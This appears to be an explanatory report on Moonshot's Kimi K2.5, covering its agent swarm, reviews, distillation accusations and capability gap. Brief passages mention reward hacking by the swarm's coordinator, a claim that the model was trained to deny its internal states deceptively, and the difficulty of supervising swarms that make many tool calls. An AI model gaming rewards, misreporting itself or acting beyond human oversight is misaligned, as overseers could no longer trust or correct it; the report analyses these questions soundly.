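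Sergey Alexashenko asked the swarm to compile a spreadsheet, and it seemed to fill in about 800 cells correctly, though in a "horrible format". Changing the result afterwards was almost impossible. The coordinator had divided the work by row, and each subagent used slightly different definitions for the columns. In a table of companies, for example, one subagent might enter last year's revenue and another this year's forecast under the same heading, which would make the column useless for comparison even if every entry were accurate.

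This weakness follows from the design. Subagents work quickly because they do not read one another's work, but this also means that none of them can detect when the others have interpreted a heading differently. The coordinator could avoid the problem by sending exact definitions to every subagent or by giving each one a whole column. Mowshowitz commented that he had found it hard to get agents to assemble spreadsheets and that the prompt often seems to be at fault, so a more careful request might have worked better. Moonshot planned to let subagents communicate directly, which could also help.

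Labonne describes the same problem of inconsistent columns, but he was summarising other people's comments and probably had Alexashenko's in mind. He also mentions users who were pleased with parallel web research and with collecting data on many topics at once.

In *Introduction to Kimi k2.5*, the anonymous blogger algieg asked the swarm to report in a PDF which AI models people used most. The swarm took about ten and a half minutes and produced a neatly formatted report, but some of the data was out of date and it confused January 2025 with January 2026. A single agent can make the same mistake, and algieg did not run one for comparison.

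### What a swarm costs

Moonshot did not publish the swarm's computing costs, and The Batch criticised the omission in *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. A team of agents can be cheaper than a single agent on a long job, because the single agent has to keep resending a growing record of its work.

Suppose each step adds one unit of text to the record. An agent that takes *n* steps processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units of input in total. For the 20 lookups above, a single agent would process 20,100 units over its 200 steps. Twenty subagents with 10 steps each would process 55 units apiece, or 1,100 together. Moonshot charges a sixth of the normal price for repeated input, but the single agent's input would still cost about ten times as much. Real swarms lose some of this advantage because each subagent needs its own instructions and may repeat another's searches.

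Bhabra works for Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models and wrote its own version of the swarm. He used it with K2.6 to look for security problems in a program of 512 files. The swarm used 5.6 million tokens and cost about $6.70. A single Claude Opus agent used 27.7 million tokens to get through about 7 per cent of the same files, and Bhabra projected that it would cost about $300 to cover the whole program.

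The saving is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. Opus is more expensive, and Bhabra did not test one K2.6 agent working alone. He also did not report how many genuine problems each method found, so the cheaper audit may have been worse. Other subagents rejected about half of the swarm's initial findings in a checking step that Doubleword had added to Moonshot's design.

The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis found the opposite when it tested teams of Claude agents on WideSearch. According to gu-log's *Kimi K2.5 Trains an Agent Commander with RL* (2026), a blog post partly narrated by Claude, the firm gave 30 tasks twice each to a single Opus 4.6 agent and to a team. The single agent scored 64.8 per cent for $93 and the team scored 53.8 per cent for $131, which shows that adding agents can raise the cost and lower the quality. The experiment cannot support gu-log's conclusion that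 a trained coordinator beats one that merely follows a prompt, because SemiAnalysis did not run Kimi on those tasks. The firm also stopped every attempt after 30 minutes, though some of the tasks can take hours.

### An independent test of coordinators

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as coordinators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The benchmark is unrelated to Moonshot's in-house test, which has a similar name. Every coordinator used the same software and chose its subagents from the same six small models. Coordinators could not use the task's tools or answer by themselves, so they could succeed only by delegating.

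K2.5 averaged 32.8. GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5, and the open-weight models Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1 all scored above 40. K2.5's best placings were second, behind GPT-5.4, in finding the causes of software failures and in a treasure hunt in which it directed scouts and carriers around a map. No model scored much above 10 on either task.

Kimi K2.5's weakest results came on work that Moonshot had trained it to divide among agents. It scored 36.5 on bulk downloads, compared with 79.5 for DeepSeek. On 50 tasks from WideSearch, it scored 12.1, while DeepSeek scored 30.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. Moonshot had reported 79.0 for the swarm on the same measure.

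Most of the drop from 79.0 probably comes from the setup. The small models scored 5 to 8 on these tasks when they worked alone, and even the best coordinator did not reach 40 with them. K2.5 had learned to direct versions of itself through Moonshot's two tools, and here it had to direct other companies' models with different commands. But the setup does not fully explain why K2.5 scored so far below DeepSeek, which directed the same small models through the same unfamiliar software. What K2.5 learned in training did not carry over well to this system.

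Gao and colleagues also measured how many subagents ran at once and how much time that saved. K2.5 ran more at once than any other model, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Moonshot had evidently succeeded in teaching K2.5 to work in parallel, and the model still tended to do so after the change of software, but it benefited less.

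The researchers ran a comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5 that Moonshot had not published for K2.5, letting a single agent keep revising its work until it had used as much computing as a swarm. The swarm still did better on three of four kinds of task, including WideSearch, so its advantage did not come only from extra computing. Part of it may have come from the other models that Haiku could use as subagents. Without a similar test of K2.5, nobody can say how much of its gain in Moonshot's results came from good coordination and how much from extra computing.

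## Zvi Mowshowitz's February 2026 review

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose review supplied several of the user comments above, writes a newsletter about developments in AI. When McKenzie interviewed him in *Bet on it*, he accepted the label "public intellectual" and added "rogue journalist about AI". His former teammate Gary recalls in *Zvi Mowshowitz* that Mowshowitz had earlier played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, designed games and worked as a sports bookmaker.

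Mowshowitz published the review by 5 February 2026, when the newsletter TLDR AI summarised it in *Inside Codex, Gemini's growth, AI eats SaaS* (2026), so it covers at most the model's first nine days. He recommended K2.5 to people who wanted something cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5, but criticised Moonshot for ignoring catastrophic risks. TLDR AI's summary included the recommendation but not the criticism.

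### How he judged the model

Mowshowitz collected benchmark results and other people's comments on K2.5, sorted most of the comments into positive and sceptical, and then gave his own opinion. He did not report testing the model himself. He considers benchmarks useful but easy to read too much into.

K2.5 scored −11 on AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test. That was worse than the best American models (GPT-5.2 at −4, Claude Opus 4.5 at +10 and Gemini 3 Pro at +13), but Mowshowitz pointed out that most models score far below −11 because they guess when they should decline to answer.

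Mowshowitz also treats the volume and tone of comments as evidence. In his November review of K2 Thinking, he noted that fewer people had written about it than he would expect for an important release. He found the early reactions to K2.5 "unusually positive". Someone who follows every major release can make that comparison better than someone who reads about only one model, but the number of comments also depends on publicity and price. Two coding tools offered K2.5 for free at launch, which would have produced more comments regardless of its quality.

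He printed five comments under each heading, so readers cannot use them to check his impression. Some of the praise was also narrow. A user called 0xSero preferred the look of one K2.5 design to anything they could get from Opus or GPT, though the design had bugs. Another user, Kromem, asks every new model the same series of questions. Kromem said K2.5 was the first to challenge a date involving the early computer ENIAC, but warned that the insight in its reasoning did not always appear in the final answer.

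### The verdict

Mowshowitz was reporting a consensus when he called K2.5 "a solid model, by all accounts now the leading open weights model". He thought it excellent for its price and credited Moonshot with innovations in the swarm. He considered it an excellent way to run OpenClaw, the agent that Jiayuan Zhang had tested, for people who could not afford Opus 4.5 or did not want to pay for it.

The independent indices support the first part of this verdict, although it soon went out of date. Two weeks after K2.5's release, Labonne reassessed it against three newer open-weight models, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5. Mowshowitz had expected people to use K2.5 only until something better appeared.

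His advice about Opus is more durable because he did not claim that K2.5 was as good. He also took K2.5's low score on WeirdML seriously. An agent such as OpenClaw calls the model many times, so a lower price saves a lot of money, and users had praised K2.5's tool calls in particular. The advice is less convincing for changes to large existing programs, where developers found that K2.5 needed more correction.

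Mowshowitz also concluded from Moonshot's advertising that the company was admitting Opus 4.5 was the model to beat. Moonshot had promised 90 per cent of what Opus could do for a seventh of the price. He compared this to old car advertisements that boasted of better mileage than a Honda Civic and a smoother ride than a Ford Taurus, from which an attentive viewer learned that the Civic and the Taurus were good cars.

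This is fair but incomplete. Moonshot took the comparison from Zhang, who happened to be replacing a Claude subscription, and its main benchmark table gave equal space to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The promised saving was also calculated from the prices of Zhang's subscriptions. Those prices are a poor guide to the cost of a particular job because they do not show how much work each one allowed.

Near the end of the review, Mowshowitz wrote that after an early burst of activity K2.5 had "settled into its slot in the rotation for many". He gave no usage figures, and the model had been out for only nine days, which is very little time for habits to settle. In the same passage he quoted a developer whose hosts were all still overloaded. The remark may describe the people he follows, who try each new model as it appears, but it is weak evidence about companies, which take longer to choose a model.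 Cursor, for example, released its product based on K2.5 more than a month later.

### The case against running it locally

Mowshowitz advised most people not to run K2.5 on their own computers. He saw lower prices and higher speed as the main practical benefits of open weights, and home users give up both. They also have to configure the model themselves, and mistakes can make it much worse. He made exceptions for people who enjoy running models themselves, want to learn from it or have a rare need to keep everything on their own machine.

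Alex Cheema's demonstration on two Mac Studios had started an argument about this. Joe Weisenthal asked whether it ended worries about "token subsidy", the suspicion that AI companies sell their services below cost and will have to raise prices. If people can run a comparable model on a desktop computer, they have an alternative when prices rise. A user called Mani found the setup too slow but expected better chips and software to fix that. Noah Brier replied that desktop models were still worse and slower, and that open-source supporters claimed otherwise every few months.

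Falling costs help home users less than Mani's answer suggests. Hosts also buy chips and improve their software, so their prices should fall too. The best open-weight models have also grown. Moonshot's K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.5. Willison listed K2.5 as a 595-gigabyte download. If K3 were stored as compactly, it would take about 1.6 terabytes. Cheema's two computers had about one terabyte of memory between them.

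Clément Miao's claim that a model of K2.5's quality would meet most needs avoids this problem, because the cost of running a model of fixed quality should keep falling even if the best models keep growing. The more people want the newest model, as Mowshowitz plainly does, the less this will satisfy them.

Miao also valued open weights because users can customise the model. Mowshowitz replied that models are replaced too quickly for this to matter much, and that a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, provides "almost all the customization you actually want". This may be true for individuals, but Cursor's Composer 2 is a clear exception. Cursor trained K2.5 much further and greatly raised its score on Cursor's own benchmark, a gain that instructions alone would be unlikely to produce.

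But Cursor did not need to run the model on its own machines. According to the Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Cursor used the hosting company Fireworks for both reinforcement learning and access to the model. The example therefore counts against Mowshowitz's view of customisation but supports his view of local hardware.

Two readers replied beneath the review, and neither disputed his verdict. One wanted a powerful local computer for coding, mainly because several agents running their own tests use a lot of resources, and cared less about having a graphics card that could run the model. The other agreed that K2.5 was good but objected to the privacy policy of Moonshot's website. This reader disliked the use of customers' prompts for training and found it unclear how responsibility was divided between Moonshot's Singapore subsidiary and its Beijing headquarters.

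### The safety complaint

Under the heading "Safety Not Even Third", Mowshowitz wrote that he had found "zero talk of any strategy on catastrophic or existential risks". He distinguished these risks from the danger to an individual who hands everything over to an agent, which might delete files or leak passwords. Catastrophic risks include a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

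Moonshot AI's launch post is consistent with his complaint. The company called K2.5 "a meaningful step toward AGI for the open-source community". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person at most mental work. The company did not discuss in the post how such a system might cause harm or whether it had tested for this. It came closest when it mentioned reward hacking by the swarm's coordinator, which it treated as an obstacle to good performance.

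Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for one that stays on its developer's servers. A company can withdraw a hosted model or block a customer who misuses it, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Safeguards trained into the model are also weak protection. In *On Kimi K3*, his review of Moonshot's next major model, Mowshowitz called it foolish to depend on them, because the worst user could remove them once the weights were public. A published safety plan would not have solved that problem for K2.5, but it could have shown outsiders what Moonshot had checked before releasing the weights.

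The swarm added to his concern. He objected to the argument that open-weight models are safe because few people push them to their limits, since Moonshot had made running many agents at once a central feature. A swarm can make up to 1,500 tool calls on a single job, so a person supervising it would struggle to follow every action. Mowshowitz expected an incident at some point and was surprised that a large one had not already happened.

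At launch, the swarm was less exposed to misuse than this suggests, because Moonshot ran it only on its own website, where it could monitor customers and cut them off. That protection was temporary because other people could write their own version, as Doubleword later did. The extra danger from a swarm also depends on how well it coordinates, and K2.5 later coordinated poorly when using unfamiliar software and subagents.

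### What the lack of worry can show

Mowshowitz then found some reassurance in the same lack of concern. Moonshot had few if any safety measures, there had been no major incident, and people did not seem worried about one. He wrote that if K2.5 were that capable, people "would not dare be this chill" about it, or at least he hoped so.

The strength of this inference depends on how people would have behaved if the model had been dangerous. Let *D* mean that a model is dangerous, *H* that it is harmless, and *S* that the first days after its release are calm. Bayes' rule gives the odds of danger after a calm start:

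$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(H \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid H)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(H)}$$

As an illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and expects 95 per cent of harmless releases to start calmly. If only 5 per cent of dangerous releases would also start calmly, a calm start lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If 60 per cent of them would, it lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent. Mowshowitz's inference depends on something like the first case, but there are good reasons to expect the second.

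Moonshot's silence about risks does not seem to depend on how capable its models are. When the company announced K3, a much stronger model, Mowshowitz again found almost nothing about risks or ways to reduce them. This time he was not reassured, and he put the chance that people would regret allowing the release at about 10 per cent and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2 per cent. If Moonshot says equally little about weak and strong models, readers cannot infer from its silence whether K2.5 was weak or strong.

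The absence of incidents is slightly better evidence, but it is still weak because the review appeared so soon after K2.5's release. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the K3 review, expected K3 to enable huge problems, though "not quickly", because AI develops faster than its users can carry out their plans. The same delay would apply to K2.5. Moonshot also would not necessarily learn of misuse on a private copy.

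Observers may also stay calm because others seem unworried, without anyone having examined the model. Mowshowitz had wrongly predicted that a serious incident would happen before this point. Either earlier models were less dangerous than he thought, or harm takes longer to appear than he expected. If harm takes longer, a quiet first week is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

Direct tests of a model's abilities are a better way to judge its danger. K2.5's weak result on WeirdML is some evidence that it was less capable than its best scores suggested, though WeirdML tests the design of machine-learning programs, which is a different skill from breaking into computers.

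### DeTure's model-welfare ranking

Mowshowitz included a comment from the independent researcher Skylar DeTure among the sceptical ones, introducing it as "a troubling sign". DeTure had ranked K2.5 last of 104 models for "model welfare", the idea that an AI system might have experiences or interests that matter morally. K2.5 had denied being able to introspect, or observe its own internal states, in 39 of 40 conversations, compared with 21 of 40 for K2 Thinking and 3 of 40 for GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting. DeTure concluded that Moonshot had trained K2.5 to deceive people about its internal state.

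*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) describes the method in detail. In each conversation, the model chooses a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, answers it, and then receives a survey about what the activity was like. The survey has 16 scales from 1 to 10, such as "cool" to "warm" and "automatic" to "intentional", and its introduction cites research on introspection in language models. Another language model labels the replies as denying, hedging or engaging.

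DeTure's *Notes on Kimi-K2.5* gives one example in full. K2.5 wrote itself a request to describe processing a prompt as a journey through impossible architecture, and responded with a vivid first-person piece. It then declined the survey, replying that it had no subjective experiences and that the piece had been "surrealist poetry, not phenomenological reportage". It offered to discuss how its architecture worked instead.

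If K2.5 has no experiences, declining to rate them is the honest answer, though DeTure regards this refusal as silencing a mind that may have something to report. A writer can describe a dragon's feelings without claiming to be a dragon, so the creative piece does not contradict the refusal. DeTure acknowledges in the later paper that the test measures whether a model's statements about itself are consistent and cannot establish whether they are true.

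DeTure's evidence for deception comes from studies in which models detected or controlled some of their internal activity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) reports contrary results from tests of 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can compare a model's reports about its knowledge with direct measurements of it. K2.5 had denied both detecting its activations and having experiences. These are different things, so even if K2.5 has some access to its internal activity, that would contradict only the first denial.

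The ranking also depended heavily on what DeTure counted. In the *Notes*, the 39 cases are refusals to take part in the survey, and K2.5's rate is five times K2 Thinking's. The figures in the review make it less than twice as high. The later paper covers 115 models and scores denial in both the first stage and the survey. Without the smaller deductions for hedged answers, the scores work out as follows, with 100 meaning no denial:

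| Model | Denial in first stage | Denial in survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 models | 82–95% | 82–95% | 5–18 |

K2.5 still denied experience in every survey, but it was no longer last overall. The change for GPT-5.1 is more surprising. DeTure had earlier put its rate at a thirteenth of K2.5's, or about 3 conversations in 40, whereas 85 per cent would be 34 in 40. GPT-5.1 may have filled in the survey while denying that it had experiences, and a count of refusals would not include those denials.

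The ranking does show that K2.5 responded to this survey differently from K2 Thinking, and the difference is too large to be chance, whether K2 Thinking's true count was 21 or the 8 that "five times" implies. Training is the likely cause, but Moonshot may not have deliberately taught the model to deny experience. K2.5 learned partly from example answers written by other models and could have picked up the habit from them.

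Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements through the training of two families of small models. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the general text the models first learned from, but common in the example conversations used later. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence about a model's inner life than a trained claim to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the details may not hold for K2.5, but the reasoning applies to any model whose developer has shaped how it talks about itself. By that reasoning, K2 Thinking's greater willingness to answer the survey was no better evidence about its inner life than K2.5's refusal.

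There is also no known case to check a welfare ranking against. Xiao (2026) argues that no independent test can show whether a welfare measure tracks anything real. DeTure's scale assumes that a model is worse off the more often it denies having experiences, and the survey cannot test that assumption.

DeTure also makes a safety argument that does not depend on whether K2.5 is conscious. A model trained to misreport its own states in one area might become less honest about itself in others, including its intentions. In an experiment DeTure cites as support, a model trained to write insecure code then behaved badly on about 20 per cent of unrelated questions. The parallel holds only if the denials are false. DeTure proposes comparing models' denial rates with how faithfully their written reasoning reflects what they do, but leaves this to future work.

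## Signs that the model learned from Claude

Soon after the release, users noticed that K2.5 sometimes introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude. Many suspected distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale, and three US security agencies made a similar accusation in September. Anthropic referred to "Kimi models" in its statement but did not name K2.5.

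### What K2.5 called itself

A model usually learns its name from the system prompt. In *Which Model Are You?*, a conversation on Moonshot AI's site, K2.5 said it knew it was Kimi because its instructions included the name. Developers who call the model directly can leave those instructions out. When a user called Enrico did so and asked "who are you?", the model said it was Claude. Another user, Moon, found that it called itself Kimi, Claude, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at different times, and tended to keep whichever name it gave first. Mowshowitz, who quotes both users, added that even a system prompt did not reliably prevent the mistake.

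The post *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports how 102 models answered questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. K2.5 named another model 39 per cent of the time, the second-highest rate after DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's 77 per cent. More than a third of the models gave a wrong name at least once, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which called itself ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in answer to another.

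One user on Hugging Face blamed the behavior on heavily quantized copies of K2.5. Such copies may make it worse, but they are not the main cause, because Moonshot acknowledged the behavior and gave a different explanation.

On 29 January, two days after the release, Moonshot AI removed the default system prompt from the downloadable model because it "might cause confusion to users and unexpected behaviours". Moonshot did not explain the confusion, so the change may have been unrelated to the model's name. If the default prompt identified the model as Kimi, as the prompt in Moonshot's example code does, removing it would have made the model give the wrong name more often.

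A Hugging Face user, tzzhangyajun, reported in *返回的内容为claude的思考过程的数据格式* that signs of Claude appeared in response to a prompt unrelated to identity. The user asked K2.5 to draw an elephant with an image tool, and at least 60 per cent of the time the reply was in the data format of Claude's reasoning and contained a Claude model name. The user had reached K2.5 through the hosting company Together, whose software may have contributed.

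### Where the name could have come from

Three Moonshot employees answered questions on Reddit on the day the company removed the prompt. *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that they said K2.5 would very probably call itself Kimi with the right system prompt. With an empty prompt, they said, it entered an "undefined area", where its answer reflected its general training data. Moonshot had given extra weight to recent coding material from the internet, which often mentions Claude.

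Web text could well explain part of K2.5's preference for calling itself Claude. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a 2026 experiment, included OLMo-3-32B, an open model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The model called itself GPT in 25.6 per cent of its answers and Claude in 4.0 per cent, so web text alone can give a model another model's name. The higher rate for GPT fits the 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in OLMo-3's training data. For web text to explain K2.5's preference for Claude, Moonshot's data would have to be quite different from OLMo-3's. The extra coding material might be enough to make that difference. Moonshot may also have trained K2.5 specifically not to call itself ChatGPT, a common problem in open-weight models, which would make Claude a more likely answer.

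The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing any that named a model or an AI company. OLMo now called itself Claude 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent after the same training on answers written by people. In a further test on three other models, rewriting Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of them, so the effect came mostly from Claude's style. A model apparently learns from the web to associate that style with Claude, and then calls itself Claude when it learns to write that way.

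Distillation and web text can therefore combine to cause the problem, and deleting the word "Claude" from copied answers would not prevent it. The answers need not have come directly from Anthropic, because people post Claude's writing on websites and in public code. K2.5 could also have picked up the habit from K2 Thinking, whose answers Moonshot used to fine-tune K2.5.

The experiment also shows why a model's answers about its own identity are weak evidence. Fine-tuning on a thousand answers can make a model give the wrong name half the time, so the frequency of the mistake is very little help in estimating how much of Claude's output a developer used. The version given in the answer doesn't identify the source either, because the fine-tuned models mostly gave the names of older and better-known models from the right family.

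A correct name is also weak evidence that a model did not learn from Claude. On 17 July, Moonshot's later model K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers to a direct question, according to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*. Three days later, it answered "Kimi" all ten times. The researchers suspected that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

On Reddit, Moonshot's employees also argued that K2.5 beat Claude on many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. This is a poor defence against the charge of distillation, because a model that learns partly from Claude also learns from other material and from its own practice, so it can outscore Claude on some tests. K2.5 still trailed Claude Opus 4.5 on the best-known coding tests.

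### Evidence from its writing

Some users thought they recognised Claude in K2.5's style. One, armistice, was certain that Moonshot had trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's outputs "in a not-very-tactful way", and thought its personality was clearly worse than that of the July 2025 K2. Another, viemccoy, had liked earlier Kimi models because they answered unlike any other model, even though they were often worse at calling tools. This user loved Opus but did not want Kimi to sound like it.

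EQ-Bench's comparison of models' writing, however, suggests that K2.5 wrote less like Claude than its predecessor, K2 Thinking, did. According to Henk Poley, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the comparison put K2.5 close to Grok and GLM-4.7, and K2 Thinking closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Poley thought that GLM-4.7 itself derived from Gemini 3 Pro.

This result counts against the idea that Claude's prose shaped K2.5's general style, but it does not rule out distillation. Moonshot could have used Claude's output mainly for code and tool calls, which would leave few traces in a story or an essay. The result also does not show that Moonshot trained K2.5 on Grok. Two models can write alike because they share sources or because their developers rewarded the same kind of answer.

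The lost character can be explained without Claude. Moonshot's employees said on Reddit that each release changes the personality somewhat, and that a consistent "writing taste" is hard to keep because the reward model, which scores answers during training, keeps changing. Users also disagreed about whether K2.5 had become bland. In the Hacker News discussion that vinhnx started, the user Alifatisk wrote that it "speaks very human like".

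### Tests that could separate the explanations

Moonshot's training records would show whether K2.5 learned from Claude, but the company has not published them. A copy of the model from before Moonshot fine-tuned it on example answers would also help, but Moonshot released only the finished model. If the earlier copy already called itself Claude, the name must have come from the general training data. If the habit appeared only after fine-tuning, the example answers would be the likely source.

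Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 with another method. He wrote the opening of its replies, and K3 continued with model names that include a date, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". The real Claude models never use such names for themselves, so K3 probably did not learn them from Claude's ordinary answers. The names do appear in records of requests to Anthropic's service, which a company that collected Claude's output might keep. But programmers also write them in public code, so they are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that K3 learned from Claude. The Claude model name in tzzhangyajun's K2.5 results could also have come from either source.

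*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a test in which researchers told models they were Claude and checked whether anything besides the name changed. GLM 5.2's share of uncensored answers about sensitive Chinese topics rose from 17 to 85 per cent, and it used more of Claude's typical phrases. K3's style hardly changed. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88 per cent of its answers with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you", while K3 did so in 11 per cent, whether or not it was told it was Claude.

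The researchers concluded that any Claude material in K3's training had blended into how it normally responds, but the result would look much the same if K3 had learned very little from Claude. K3 came out almost six months after K2.5, and Moonshot may have trained it on different data. Anyone could repeat these tests on a downloaded copy of K2.5, which Moonshot cannot alter as it may have altered the K3 it hosts.

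### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic had different evidence, because it could examine the requests sent to its own servers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, compared with 13 million to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

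According to Anthropic, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made the requests harder to recognise as a single campaign. They focused on reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, and vision. Later, Moonshot tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. Anthropic linked the requests to Moonshot because their metadata matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

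If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 3.4 million exchanges would yield 3.4 billion tokens. That is about 0.02 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens in K2.5's additional general training, but it would be a very large fine-tuning set, since a thousand answers can be enough to change a model's style.

Anthropic's evidence is much better than a model's answer to "who are you?", but outsiders cannot check it. The company did not publish the request data or say when Moonshot's campaign took place. It also competes with Moonshot, and in the same statement it used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

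Even if Moonshot sent the requests, as Anthropic says, that does not show what it did with the answers. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary testing, since Moonshot measured many of Claude's benchmark scores itself. But testing probably would not account for 3.4 million exchanges, and Anthropic says the prompts looked quite different from normal use. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also matched the timing of the requests to the company's product plans, but it reported no such match for Moonshot.

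The link to K2.5 is therefore circumstantial. The capabilities Moonshot allegedly targeted closely match K2.5's main strengths, and vision is the most significant match because K2 and K2 Thinking handled only text. The statement also appeared less than a month after K2.5's release. But Moonshot could have collected the answers for another model, including one it had not yet released. Moonshot likely used some of Claude's output to develop its models, and K2.5 was plausibly one of them, but no published evidence shows how much K2.5 gained from it.

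### The US agencies and the replies

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they alleged that Moonshot had, from mid-2025 onwards, taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models. Moonshot developed K2.5 in that period, as well as K2 Thinking and later models.

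The agencies' account matches Anthropic's, but also covers OpenAI's models and gives a starting date. It may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical details with the authorities. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the agencies' advisory. Moonshot's comments on Reddit came before all of these accusations and were about the model's name and benchmark scores, not fraudulent accounts. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's development of AI.

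Chinese officials had already responded in July to accusations about K3. The commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In talks that month, officials also defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Both replies concern whether distillation is acceptable and don't help establish whether Moonshot opened the accounts that Anthropic described.

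Reuters notes that distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. But it accuses Moonshot of breaking its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China, and of using false accounts to do so. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime. The false accounts could raise separate legal questions, regardless of what Moonshot did with the answers.

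These complaints would not apply to a company that trained on Claude's writing only because other people had posted it online, since that company would not have needed an account with Anthropic. Mowshowitz, writing before Anthropic's statement, saw "no shame in training on Claude outputs" and was more concerned that K2.5 needed a system prompt to get its own name right.

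## What the release was taken to show about the gap with US models

K2.5 came out during a long-running argument about how far open-weight models trail the best American ones. Some people thought the gap had nearly closed, while others thought K2.5 was a year behind. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suggests it was roughly six to nine months behind. Anthropic released a stronger model nine days later, and several open-weight models overtook K2.5 during the spring.

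### Early reactions

On launch day, Artificial Analysis described K2.5 as "now closer than ever to the frontier". K2.5 scored four points below GPT-5.2 on the firm's index. The firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, puts the gap a year earlier at about 13 points. At that time, a version of DeepSeek V3 led the open-weight models with 22, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led overall with 35.

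Eleanor Berger, who had praised K2.5's tool calls, thought its release was "bigger than that DeepSeek moment a year ago" because she believed it matched the best proprietary models in real use as well as on benchmarks. The DeepSeek moment was the release in January 2025 of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only four months earlier. One of the analyses listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, financial markets reacted badly to R1 but soon recovered.

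Mowshowitz also quotes two users who were less impressed. Medo42 thought K2.5 was a year behind the frontier. A user called k tried it in OpenCode and found it not much better than Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released eight months earlier.

Artificial Analysis compared points on an index, Medo42 estimated a delay, and Berger judged how well the model did her work. A gap in points doesn't convert to a fixed number of months, because the conversion depends on how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI calculates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A five-point ECI gap equals about four months at the faster rate and ten at the slower one.

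### The delay in months

K2.5 scored 148.4 on the ECI, between two OpenAI models that each had the top score when they were released. OpenAI released o3 (147.1) on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 (150.0) on 7 August. K2.5 came out 9.4 months after o3 and 5.7 months after GPT-5, so it was roughly six to nine months behind.

This method gives a range because companies release models weeks or months apart and the scores rarely match. Counting from the last leading model that K2.5 had passed makes the delay too long, and counting from the first one it had not passed makes it too short. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to the scores. The line that Epoch fitted to the leading models reached K2.5's level around 20 June 2025, which makes the delay 7.3 months.

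The distance to GPT-5.2 offers a rough check. K2.5 was 5.4 points behind it, and GPT-5.2 was already 1.5 months old. At 14 points a year, the delay in months is:

$$\frac{5.4}{14} \times 12 + 1.5 \approx 6.1$$

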